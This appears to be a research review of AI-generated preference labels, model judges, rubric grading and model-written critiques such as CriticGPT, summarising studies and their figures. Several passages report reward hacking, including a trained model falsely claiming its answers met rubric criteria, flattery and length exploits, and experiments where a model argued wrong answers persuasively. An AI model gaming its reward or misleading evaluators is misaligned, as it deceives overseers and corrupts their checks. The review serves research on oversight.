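Accuracy rose with model size, up to the largest model at 52 billion parameters. Reasoning before choosing improved the larger models' accuracy considerably, and averaging over five samples of reasoning improved it a little more. From the trend, the researchers forecast that models above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

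Two features of the test limit what can be concluded from the forecast. The researchers wrote and ranked the pairs themselves, so accuracy here means agreement with Anthropic's staff. In some of the new pairs, they also ranked an answer that engages with a sensitive question above one that evades it. The human labels were collected earlier, when, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, the instructions to crowd workers probably favoured evasive answers. The preference model trained on those labels may have scored lower as a result.

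A clean test of the forecast would compare a much larger model with a human-trained preference model on the same 438 pairs. Lee and colleagues provide the closest later evidence. They measured agreement with human preferences on three tasks, using the largest PaLM 2 model as the labeler and starting both preference models from the smallest.

| Task | Labeler, best prompt | Preference model, AI labels | Preference model, human labels |
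|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

The labeler matched the human-trained preference model on harmlessness and came close on summaries, but trailed by seven points on helpfulness. The scores are not strictly comparable because the labeler and the preference models were tested on different items. On summaries, the labeler was tested only on pairs where annotators felt confident. The human-trained models had an advantage too, because their training and test labels came from the same source.

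So the forecast looks about right for harmlessness, which most of the new pairs tested, and too optimistic for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues identify the PaLM 2 models by names such as "Large", without parameter counts, so their results can't show whether 52 billion was the right threshold. Judges have since improved a great deal on RewardBench, but those results include no human-trained preference model for comparison.

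### Larger labelers agree more with people

Lee and colleagues also compared three sizes of PaLM 2 as labelers of summaries. The smallest model agreed with human preferences 62.7% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the largest 78.0%. The smallest did worse partly because of position bias, which affected most of its choices.

Earlier researchers estimated that human annotators agreed with one another on 73% to 77% of the pairs in this dataset. The largest labeler's 78.0% is slightly higher, but it was measured only on the confident pairs, which are presumably easier.

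Changing the prompt had much less effect than changing the size of the model. The best prompts improved on the simplest one by 1.3 to 1.9 points. Worked examples raised agreement on harmlessness but lowered it on summaries and helpfulness. Averaging 16 samples of reasoning also lowered agreement on summaries, to as little as 72.8% when the sampling was most random. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, got a small gain from five samples.

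Harmlessness labels from small open models can be worse than random labels. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the Constitutional AI labeling method with two of Meta's LLaMA models, trained a preference model on each set of labels, and tested each preference model on 2,000 human-labeled pairs per task.

| Labeler | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.6% | 60.6% |
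| LLaMA 30B | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| LLaMA 7B, with worked examples | 40.6% | not tested |
| LLaMA 30B, with worked examples | 57.0% | not tested |

These figures are scores for the preference models, not the labels, but training on random labels would have given about 50%. A score of 35.6% means the preference model had learned to favour the answers people considered more harmful, and reversing all its choices would have given 64.4%.

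Yang, Klein and colleagues suggest two causes. A small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and choose the harmful one. Several of the 16 principles cover helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and the two can conflict when the user wants something dangerous.

Their own method generates one answer with a prompt that calls for a harmless response and another with a prompt that calls for a harmful one, then labels the first as better without asking a model to choose. When they instead had the 7-billion-parameter model label the same pairs, the resulting assistant was much worse. GPT-4 judged the assistant trained on the automatic labels more harmless on 86.0% of prompts. At 30 billion parameters the figure was only 54.6%, so the model's labels were nearly as useful as the automatic ones.

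### Helpfulness and harmlessness need different things from a labeler

A model has to be competent at a task to label helpfulness on it. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to label answers to Chinese and English prompts, then checked a sample of 500 pairs per category against human judgement. The labeler reasoned before scoring and saw each pair in both orders. It was right on 78.1% of pairs for open questions but only 55.6% for mathematics, and its 48.1% on multiple-choice questions was no better than guessing. It tended to favour the answer with more detail and a more attractive style.

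The repair was to supply the correct answers:

1. The labeler extracts each response's final answer and compares it with the known one.
2. Every correct response beats every wrong one.
3. The labeler compares the reasoning of the correct responses with one another. Pairs of wrong responses count as ties, which have no effect on training.

Accuracy rose to 80.0% on mathematics and 82.2% on multiple-choice questions. Like giving judges reference answers, this works only when someone already knows the correct answer.

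Harmlessness has no answer key, and people disagree about what it requires, so labels depend heavily on the instructions given to raters. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowd workers chose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded refusals to engage. For the final comparisons in *Constitutional AI*, the researchers told them to prefer a thoughtful reply when two answers were equally harmless. The measured gap in harmlessness between an assistant trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless was much smaller than in the earlier work, which Bai and colleagues attribute mainly to the new instructions.

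How often a model labeler agrees with human annotators about harmlessness depends partly on whether its principle matches the instructions the annotators received. A larger model may apply a principle more reliably, but greater size doesn't determine which principle it should apply. Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles in what they call an ad hoc way and recommend that a wider group of stakeholders rewrite them.

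This may also explain why AI labels did so well on harmlessness in training, even though they agreed with people on only about 72% of pairs. Lee and colleagues trained one assistant on AI labels and another on human labels. Human evaluators rated 88% of the first assistant's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the second and 64% for the model before reinforcement learning. The evaluators rated each answer separately, as harmless or harmful, so a useless answer could still be rated harmless.

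### Do better labels produce better assistants?

Lee and colleagues trained two summarising models that differed only in the prompt used to generate their training labels. The first set of labels agreed with people on 76.1% of pairs and the second on 78.0%. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on the second set 59% of the time, a large effect for a two-point difference in agreement.

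Their other experiments make this result look less secure. When they replaced the largest labeler with the smallest, agreement fell from 78.0% to 62.7%, but the trained model's win rate against its starting version fell only from 71% to 68%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). After correcting for summary length, both win rates were 59%. The same correction reduces the preference in the two-prompt experiment from 59% to 55%. The recipe with 78.0% agreement also beat the starting model 71% of the time in one round of human evaluation and 67% in another, so some of these differences may be noise.

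The kind of error probably matters more than the agreement rate. Suppose a labeler picks the wrong answer on a random 30% of pairs. By the formula above, the preference model learns a gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 in favour of the better answer. That is smaller than the gap from perfect labels, but the better answer still earns the higher reward. Now suppose the labeler has the same error rate because it always prefers a confident tone. The preference model can learn to reward that tone, and the assistant can learn to use it.

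The smallest PaLM 2 model's errors may have been relatively harmless, because averaging its labels over both response orders would have turned many position-driven errors into labels near 0.5.

A preference model's accuracy also doesn't reliably predict the final result. In the two-prompt experiment, the preferred summaries came from training with the less accurate preference model, which agreed with people on 74.2% of held-out pairs, compared with 77.9% for the other. Similarly, the assistant trained with LLaMA 30B's labels avoided harm reasonably well, judging by the sample outputs, although its preference model scored below chance. Adding worked examples raised the preference model's accuracy to 57.0%, but the assistant then gave almost the same apologetic reply to everything, including a user who had just mentioned taking a flight to Atlanta.

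Li, Xiao and colleagues provide stronger evidence that label quality matters. They trained one 13-billion-parameter model with the basic labels, which were 58.6% accurate overall, and another with the repaired labels, which were 68.4% accurate. After 360 training steps, the first model's average score on four standard benchmarks had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4, while the second's was unchanged. The better labels prevented this decline but did not clearly add ability. On school mathematics, the first model improved somewhat and the second did not, although the second's mathematics labels were much more accurate.

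### When training exploits the labeler's errors

Li, Xiao and colleagues also asked human evaluators which of two answers they preferred and whether each answer met the basic requirements of the prompt. The table shows results for 240 prompts.

| Model | Preferred to starting model | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 62.9% |
| Basic labels, middle of training | 58.1% | 58.3% |
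| Basic labels, late in training | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| Repaired labels, middle of training | 56.9% | 65.0% |

The model trained on basic labels gave fewer satisfactory answers than the starting model, but people still preferred its answers. Most of its wins came from adding detail and polish to answers that were already good, though the added detail also introduced errors. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting model gave the line, while the trained model added more verses and an inaccurate explanation. The repaired model leads the starting model by only five prompts, but it leads the model trained on basic labels by 16.

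This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Training makes this more likely because the assistant keeps changing while the preference model stays fixed. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the assistant moves towards answers unlike any in the preference model's training data, so the scores become less reliable as training continues. Bai and colleagues saw this in their own assistants, which, after too much training, became overly harsh or answered most harmful prompts by telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

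More capable judges make reward hacking less severe. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a 2026 paper, trained models against judges built on Qwen3 1.7B, then had the much larger GPT-oss 120B score their answers. Every trained model eventually received very high rewards from its own judge. The scores from GPT-oss 120B collapsed during training when the judge gave verdicts without reasoning, but peaked higher and fell less when the judge reasoned first.

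### Rubrics and model graders

Some training methods drop the preference model and have a judge score each new answer directly. Lee and colleagues tried this with the smallest PaLM 2 model, which rated summaries from 1 to 10. People preferred summaries from the model trained this way to those from the four-step method with the same labeler 60% of the time, or 56% after correction for length. Direct scoring avoids relying on an outdated preference model. But the judge has to run on every answer during training, which takes a lot of compute if the judge is large, whereas the four-step method needs each label only once.

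Recent work often gives the judge a separate rubric for each prompt. This extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks that no program can check, but it also creates new opportunities for reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the known exploits, and introduces a testbed that biases the judge to study how models discover the bias during training.

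In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training increasingly claimed that its answer satisfied the rubric, even when the derivation that the rubric asked for was missing. By step 600, all eight answers earned full marks on 41.2% of prompts. On those prompts, training could not use the rubric score to tell a real derivation from a claimed one. The researchers regraded suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote the text supporting each criterion.

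Other remedies change the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs to check criteria where possible and, for each remaining criterion, shows the judge only the context it needs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that a fixed template is less likely to keep earning points. All answers to the same prompt are still scored on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

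*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric, and compares the training judge with three frontier models from different families. Stronger training judges still gave some undeserved credit, but much less of it. They could not make up for a rubric that left out important faults. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model before training.

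For example, a rubric for the travel post about Hawaii might award points for naming five beaches, describing the food and suggesting an itinerary. A model could then earn full marks with a dull post that invents two of the beaches. Even a judge that applied those three criteria perfectly would give the post full marks, unless the rubric also required the beaches to exist.

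## How far model-written critiques help people find flaws

A critique usually goes to a person, who can check the claimed flaw and reject it, whereas a developer can feed a judge's verdict straight into training unchecked. A critique may help the person report more flaws, reach a more accurate verdict, or supply labels that train a better model, but none of these guarantees the others. In the integer example, a critic might correctly point out that B miscounts and that A shows no working. A reader who had noticed neither flaw would then report two, but might be no surer which answer is better.

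### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues tested whether model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries that cover one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. They asked paid human annotators to write as many different critiques of each summary as they could.

The researchers' best model wrote some of the summaries, people wrote others honestly, and the same people wrote a third set, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Labelers criticised each kind with and without help, and a different labeler handled each of the six conditions. Those with help saw up to eight critiques from the same model, with duplicates removed, ranked by how helpful the model estimated each to be. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

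Labelers who saw model-written critiques reported about 50% more flaws than unaided labelers and took hardly any longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but they also found more major and critical ones. Labelers found flaws in 54% of the model's summaries without critiques and 78% with them, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

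These numbers would also rise if labelers accepted false critiques. To check for this, the researchers had the writer of each misleading summary record the planted flaw, then judge whether other labelers had found it and whether their critiques were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques the writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
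| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The gain on planted flaws is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. Because the share of valid critiques barely changed, invalid critiques increased along with valid ones. By these figures, labelers made about 0.23 invalid critiques per summary without help and 0.39 with it.

Labelers also reported more flaws when they saw more critiques. In an earlier trial, they reported 0.74 flaws per answer without help, 1.06 with four model critiques and 1.31 with eight. The critic had learned from critiques by the same group of labelers, so it may have helped partly by reminding them of flaws that they or their colleagues would notice when working carefully.

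### CriticGPT

Two years later, another OpenAI team applied the idea to computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. It was trained with reinforcement learning to write critiques that people rate highly, whereas the critic of Saunders and colleagues had learned by imitating human-written ones.

This method has an obvious weakness. A person who can't tell whether a program has a bug can't tell whether a critique of it is right either. The researchers therefore built most of the training data around bugs they knew about:

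1. Contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written, inserting subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractors compared critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each critique found the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained invented problems or nitpicks, and how good it was overall.
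3. A preference model learned to predict the overall ratings, and its scores served as the critic's reward.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote their own critiques. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the model's to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. On naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's code, they preferred CriticGPT's 62.8% of the time.

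The lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use, because CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs. But a person had already caught all the natural errors, so the figure is weak evidence about errors that people overlook. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker performance mainly to shorter reviews, and then to unfamiliar programming libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They expect that some people could still outperform the model.

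Another test looked more directly at errors that people overlook. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's benefit, since the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a persuasive critique could have swayed the contractor.

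### Training compared with size

Using a larger model is another way to get a better critic. McAleese and colleagues compared this with critic training by testing models of several sizes, with and without that training. They measured size by the computation used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs, but at a given size the trained critic missed far fewer than ChatGPT.

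The researchers extrapolated the trend for ChatGPT and estimated that matching the trained critic through size alone would take about 30 times more pre-training compute.

They call the extrapolation naive, and it applies only to inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on. On naturally occurring errors, the critic could be less thorough than ChatGPT, although it made fewer false claims. It had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The factor of 30 therefore measures how much targeted training helps with the errors it targets, and a developer shouldn't expect the same gain on other errors.

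### More bugs, more false alarms

A critic can catch more bugs just by making more claims, but this also makes it more likely to report problems that don't exist. In one published sample, CriticGPT correctly warned that a program's check on file locations was insecure because a folder with a similar name could pass it. It then added other complaints and overstated how serious they were.

*Recall* is the share of real bugs that a critic catches, and *precision* is the share of its claims that are true. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance between them with a search procedure. The critic quotes a passage from the code and comments on it, in four alternative versions. The preference model keeps the best two, the critic extends each of them in four ways, and so on for four rounds, which produces 28 candidate critiques. The procedure then selects the critique with the highest value of

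r + λ · n

where r is the preference model's score, n is the number of quoted passages and λ is a bonus for length. Suppose a short critique has r = 2.0 and two comments, and a long one has r = 1.4 and five comments. With λ = 0.1 the short critique wins, 2.2 to 1.9. With λ = 0.3 the long one wins, 2.9 to 2.6.

The researchers didn't know which balance produces the best training labels, because it was too expensive to collect data and train a model separately for each setting.

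OpenAI later built a reviewer for everyday programming work and chose precision. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want the reviewer to report a problem only when the expected benefit is worth the trouble:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

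For example, suppose a correct warning saves 60 minutes, checking any warning takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A warning with a 50% chance of being right saves 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes on average, while one with a 20% chance loses a minute (12 − 5 − 8 = −1). Even a warning that is certain to be right, such as one about a typing error, isn't worth reading if fixing the error saves only a minute.

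Critics can improve in both recall and precision at once. GPT-5.1-Codex, a later release with training for code review, scored higher on both than GPT-5. GPT-5 itself caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole code base and run programs. Developers still have to choose a balance between recall and precision, but each available balance is better than before.

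### What people add to a good critic

McAleese and colleagues also had contractors start from a critique written by CriticGPT. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. These teams caught more flaws than contractors working alone and about as many as CriticGPT alone. They made fewer false claims than CriticGPT, though more than unaided contractors. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT alone, a difference within the margin of error.

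So the critic found most of the flaws, and people mostly filtered out its false claims. There is less filtering to do as critics make fewer false claims, but it may also get harder, because the remaining ones are likely to be the plausible ones. People would keep a larger role if they looked for problems the critic missed, but seeing a critique seems to discourage them from doing so.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted problems in small programs and had 29 developers write 72 reviews. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a review that named every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as automatically generated.

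| Starting point | Issues reported (mean) | Planted problems found (median) | Total time (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 50% | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 11.8 | 50% | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | 9.6 | 100% | 57 minutes |

Developers given GPT-4's reviews reported about four more issues, but no more of the planted ones. GPT-4 had named 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers found few of the rest. Two outside developers rated the extra issues that GPT-4 raised as less severe than the planted ones (1.6 against 2.2 out of 3). Developers who started without a review commented on 484 different lines of code in total, while those with GPT-4's reviews commented on 371, mostly around the places that GPT-4 had flagged. Having a review didn't save time, though the differences in time were not statistically significant.

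A current critic would find more flaws than GPT-4 did, and the complete review suggests that developers would accept what it found. But every comment in that review was correct, so the experiment can't show whether the developers checked the comments or just trusted them. With 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed smaller effects.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automatic review only after a person has finished their own, but developers may not like this. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, reported in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers generally preferred a tool that presented its review at the start to one that waited for questions, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

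### Reviews in daily use

In larger deployments, people have found model-written critiques worth acting on. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025), a survey, describes a study at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft in which the model comments that reviewers accepted led to revisions as often as human comments did. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the model reviewer's comments.

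A changed line of code suggests that a comment was useful, but it doesn't prove that the comment was right or provide any information about the bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer accepted changes now need later fixes. This would be better evidence, but they give no figures or comparison group.

The researchers also looked at whether the reviewer can effectively check code written by the same underlying model. Programmers made a change after 46% of its comments on code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and after 53% of its comments on human-written code. When the researchers limited the reviewer's reasoning, the share of known problems it found fell faster on model-written code. A reviewer may therefore need more reasoning to check a model's work than a person's.

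The largest trials have been in academic peer review. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet criticised the human reviews, for example by asking a reviewer to explain a vague objection. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group.

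Two researchers compared the original and revised versions of reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. These cases came only from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't describe the average effect of feedback. The feedback made many reviews clearer, but neither the average change in scores nor the acceptance rate (32.3% with feedback, 30.8% without) differed significantly between the groups.

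The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one review labelled as AI-generated in addition to the human ones, for less than $1 per paper, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). In a voluntary survey, respondents rated the AI reviews better than human reviews at identifying technical errors, by 0.67 points on a five-point scale. But they also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own.

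Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. These are opinions from people who knew which review came from a model, and nobody checked whether the changed evaluations were more accurate.

Newer models may emphasize minor issues even more. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) finds that the latest models, unlike earlier ones, draw most of their criticisms of a paper from its appendix. A newer critic may therefore find more real flaws but be less useful to someone who needs to know which ones matter.

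### Do critiques lead to more accurate verdicts?

Both OpenAI teams measured verdicts directly, with disappointing results. Saunders and colleagues had people compare answers and checked their choices against the combined judgement of five unaided people. Human-written critiques significantly improved a single person's accuracy, but model-written critiques produced only a small gain, within the range of random error.

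McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed automatic tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions to such hard problems, but they gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. They suspect this imbalance left the critic too weak for the bugs it had to find.

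Fact-checking provides clearer evidence of a benefit. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google DeepMind model that searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and rates a sentence as accurate or not. On 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters and 80.6% for the majority vote of raters.

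The researchers then had the model rate each sentence 50 times, and people decided the 280 sentences on which no more than 62% of the ratings agreed. On those sentences, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote among people was right 71.3% of the time. Combining the model's and people's decisions gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, which rose to 91.3% when people also saw search results and quotations that the model had selected. If people judged the same 280 sentences in both cases, this help raised their accuracy on them to about 85%, even though the model was less accurate on those sentences than people were without help.

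This is good evidence that model assistance can improve verdicts, but the version that helped left out the model's reasoning and conclusion, whereas a critique asserts that something is wrong. As raters gained practice, the evidence they were shown also stopped helping them, and versions that included more of the model's opinion began to make them less accurate.

Debate resembles a pair of opposing critiques. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people answered questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between models. Weaker models acting as judges did not improve. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the p-value for that increase is 1.0, which gives no evidence of an effect.

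### When a critique misleads

Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on the model when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Seeing only the evidence helped them when the model was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which would remove the benefit of having a person involved.

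Other researchers have tested deliberately wrong advice. In "consultancy", a single model argues for an answer and replies to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three sets of experiments, with human and model judges, in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. When people played the consultant, they caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

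Ordinary critics aren't instructed to defend falsehoods, so these experiments don't show how often critiques mislead people in practice. But a critic trained on human ratings could earn a higher reward by sounding convincing. CriticGPT's training offers some protection because the raters knew about the inserted bug and could see whether a critique had found it, though they had no such reference for the critic's other claims.

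A shared critique may also make people's opinions more alike. In a feasibility study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated work based on the same AI critique and gave scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original ICLR scores were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't establish an effect, and the critique could have settled a real disagreement. But if shared critiques do make raters agree more, a mistake in the critique will affect all their scores.

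### Better trained models

None of these trials tested whether giving critiques to human labelers leads to a better model after training. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would train one model on labels from people with critiques and another on labels from people without them, then compare the code the two models write. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but they note that it might not, because a critic can introduce its own consistent biases into the labels.

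*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more relevant to this question. It examines whether a weaker judge gives more accurate reward labels to a stronger model's answers with debate than with consultancy or the answer alone, and concludes, as its title indicates, that debate helps. It focuses mainly on the quality of the labels and gives little attention to helping human raters.

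OpenAI uses automatic checks when it trains models to write code, but Trębacz and colleagues keep these separate from the reviewer that programmers see. During training, a checker can have extra information about the task, and its false alarms are acceptable because no programmer has to read them. If one checker did both jobs, the coding model might learn to pass its checks by writing overly cautious code, and programmers would then get worse code and a less useful reviewer.

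## The gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it

Saunders and colleagues give the example of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. At the end, the narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve", which shows that the story takes place in a video game. The summary of its setting describes a medieval kingdom and never mentions the game. A good critique needs only one sentence saying that the summary should mention the video game. But a model could correctly rate this summary as probably flawed and then criticise something else, such as its description of the king.

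### Answering, detecting and explaining

Saunders and colleagues compare three abilities of the same model:

- **Generation (G):** writing an answer.
- **Discrimination (D):** telling whether an answer contains a flaw.
- **Critique (C):** stating the flaw in words.

They trained each model on all three tasks together, so that the critic would have access to whatever the answer writer had learned.

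A summary, a probability and a sentence of criticism have no common unit. The researchers therefore measured how much each ability helps to pick the better of two answers by the same model:

1. For G, they take one answer without any selection.
2. For D, the model writes two answers, and they keep the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
3. For C, the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person checks whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and they keep the answer with the less serious flaw.

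People can score the result by comparing the selected answer with an unselected one. G has a win rate of 50% by definition. Perfect selection reaches 75%, because half the time the unselected answer is already the better of the two, which counts as a tie.

Suppose D reaches 65% and C reaches 60%. The *GD gap* is 15 points, so the model can often tell when its own answers are poor. The *GC gap* is 10 points, the gain when people select answers with the help of the model's critiques. The remaining 5 points are the *CD gap*, the amount by which detection exceeds explanation.

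The CD gap is only a rough measure of the information a model has but leaves out of its critiques. A model might rate an answer as flawed because its style resembles that of a careless writer in the training data, without having detected any particular flaw. The critic also has the advantage that it can guess at flaws, because a person will reject the bad guesses, so the CD gap can even be negative.

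### Better critiques, but no smaller gap

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. Labelers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of summaries from the weakest model, compared with more than 30% from the strongest. Even so, larger models more often wrote a helpful critique of their own flawed summaries. Their critiques improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise, but the best model's critiques were still much less helpful than human ones.

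However, the CD gap on summaries was positive and roughly constant across model sizes. These two findings are compatible because detection and explanation can improve together. If a model's detection score rises from 55% to 65% and its explanation score rises from 52% to 62%, its critiques are better but the gap is still 3 points.

The researchers also used four synthetic tasks, on which a program could check every answer and critique. In one, the model adds two six-digit numbers and the critique has to name a wrong digit. The results were mixed:

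- The CD gap was positive for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the critique names a condition that the answer violates.
- It was negative for addition and for reading comprehension, so on these tasks critiques were better than the model's own ratings at selecting answers.
- It may have shrunk with size on most of the synthetic tasks, but it grew on reading comprehension.

Saunders and colleagues conclude that the gaps depend on the task, and they see no strong reason to think the improvement in self-critique is a fundamental trend. Their models had learned only by imitation, so the researchers did not know whether critics would still keep up with answer writers if both were trained with reinforcement learning.

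Developers have since trained critics, including CriticGPT, by reinforcement learning. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a two-stage method that first trains the critic to tell good answers from bad ones, then trains it to give helpful feedback without losing that ability. The method treats detection and explanation as different skills, but a critic could improve at both and still detect flaws it cannot explain.

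### Why people need the reason

A reader can check the critique of the Minecraft summary against the last line of the story, but a score that gives the summary a 90% chance of being flawed doesn't identify anything to check. People can still use a bare score to decide which answers to examine first. But if they can't find a flaw, they can't tell from the score whether the model noticed something they missed or reacted to an irrelevant feature such as writing style. The CD gap therefore matters most on tasks that people can't evaluate well alone.

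More training may not close the gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a model can put a flaw it detects into words, and that the gap could remain large despite much effort.

### From verdicts to locations

Later benchmarks cover more models but usually check less of the critique. For *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 answers to questions on mathematics, code and common misconceptions, and chose wrong answers that looked convincing. Each critic wrote an analysis and then judged the answer correct or incorrect. On mathematics and misconceptions, medium-sized and smaller models performed close to random guessing, and only the largest PaLM 2 model did clearly better. On code, even that model judged only 54.14% of answers correctly.

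Larger models were better at critiquing their own answers in mathematics, but self-critique stayed near chance on questions about misconceptions. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model can catch a calculation error by checking again, but a false belief that produced a wrong answer will also mislead the critique.

Luo and colleagues scored only the final verdict of each critique, not whether the analysis was right. In one of their examples, a shopper buys two packs of razors on a "buy one, get one free" offer and the answer charges for both. The critique correctly points out that the second pack was free. A critique that placed the error in the discount coupon would have earned the same credit, as long as it ended with "incorrect". They justify this scoring by citing earlier evidence that correct reasoning and correct final answers usually go together.

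A stricter test is to ask models where the error is. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 step-by-step mathematics solutions for *ProcessBench* and asked models to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. In one solution, the third step equates cos θ with cos(180° − θ), but the two differ for most angles. Pointing to that step is better evidence of understanding than calling the solution wrong.

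It also catches errors that a check of the final answer would miss. In the hardest of the four problem sets, 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% in the school-level set.

Scores on this benchmark are the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero. The table separates the ways one model can be stronger than another.

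| What changes | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Qwen2.5 7B: 32.6 | Qwen2.5 72B: 61.2 |
| Release | Llama 3 70B: 29.1 | Llama 3.3 70B: 58.0 |
| Reasoning | Qwen2.5 32B: 49.3 | QwQ-32B-Preview: 71.5 |

The two models in the last comparison are the same size, but one was built for reasoning, and their training may also differ in other ways. OpenAI's small reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 87.9, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. All these models judged solutions by Qwen and Llama models from 2024 or earlier, so the gains are absolute progress. The benchmark also doesn't score explanations, so a model could get credit for choosing the right step for the wrong reason.

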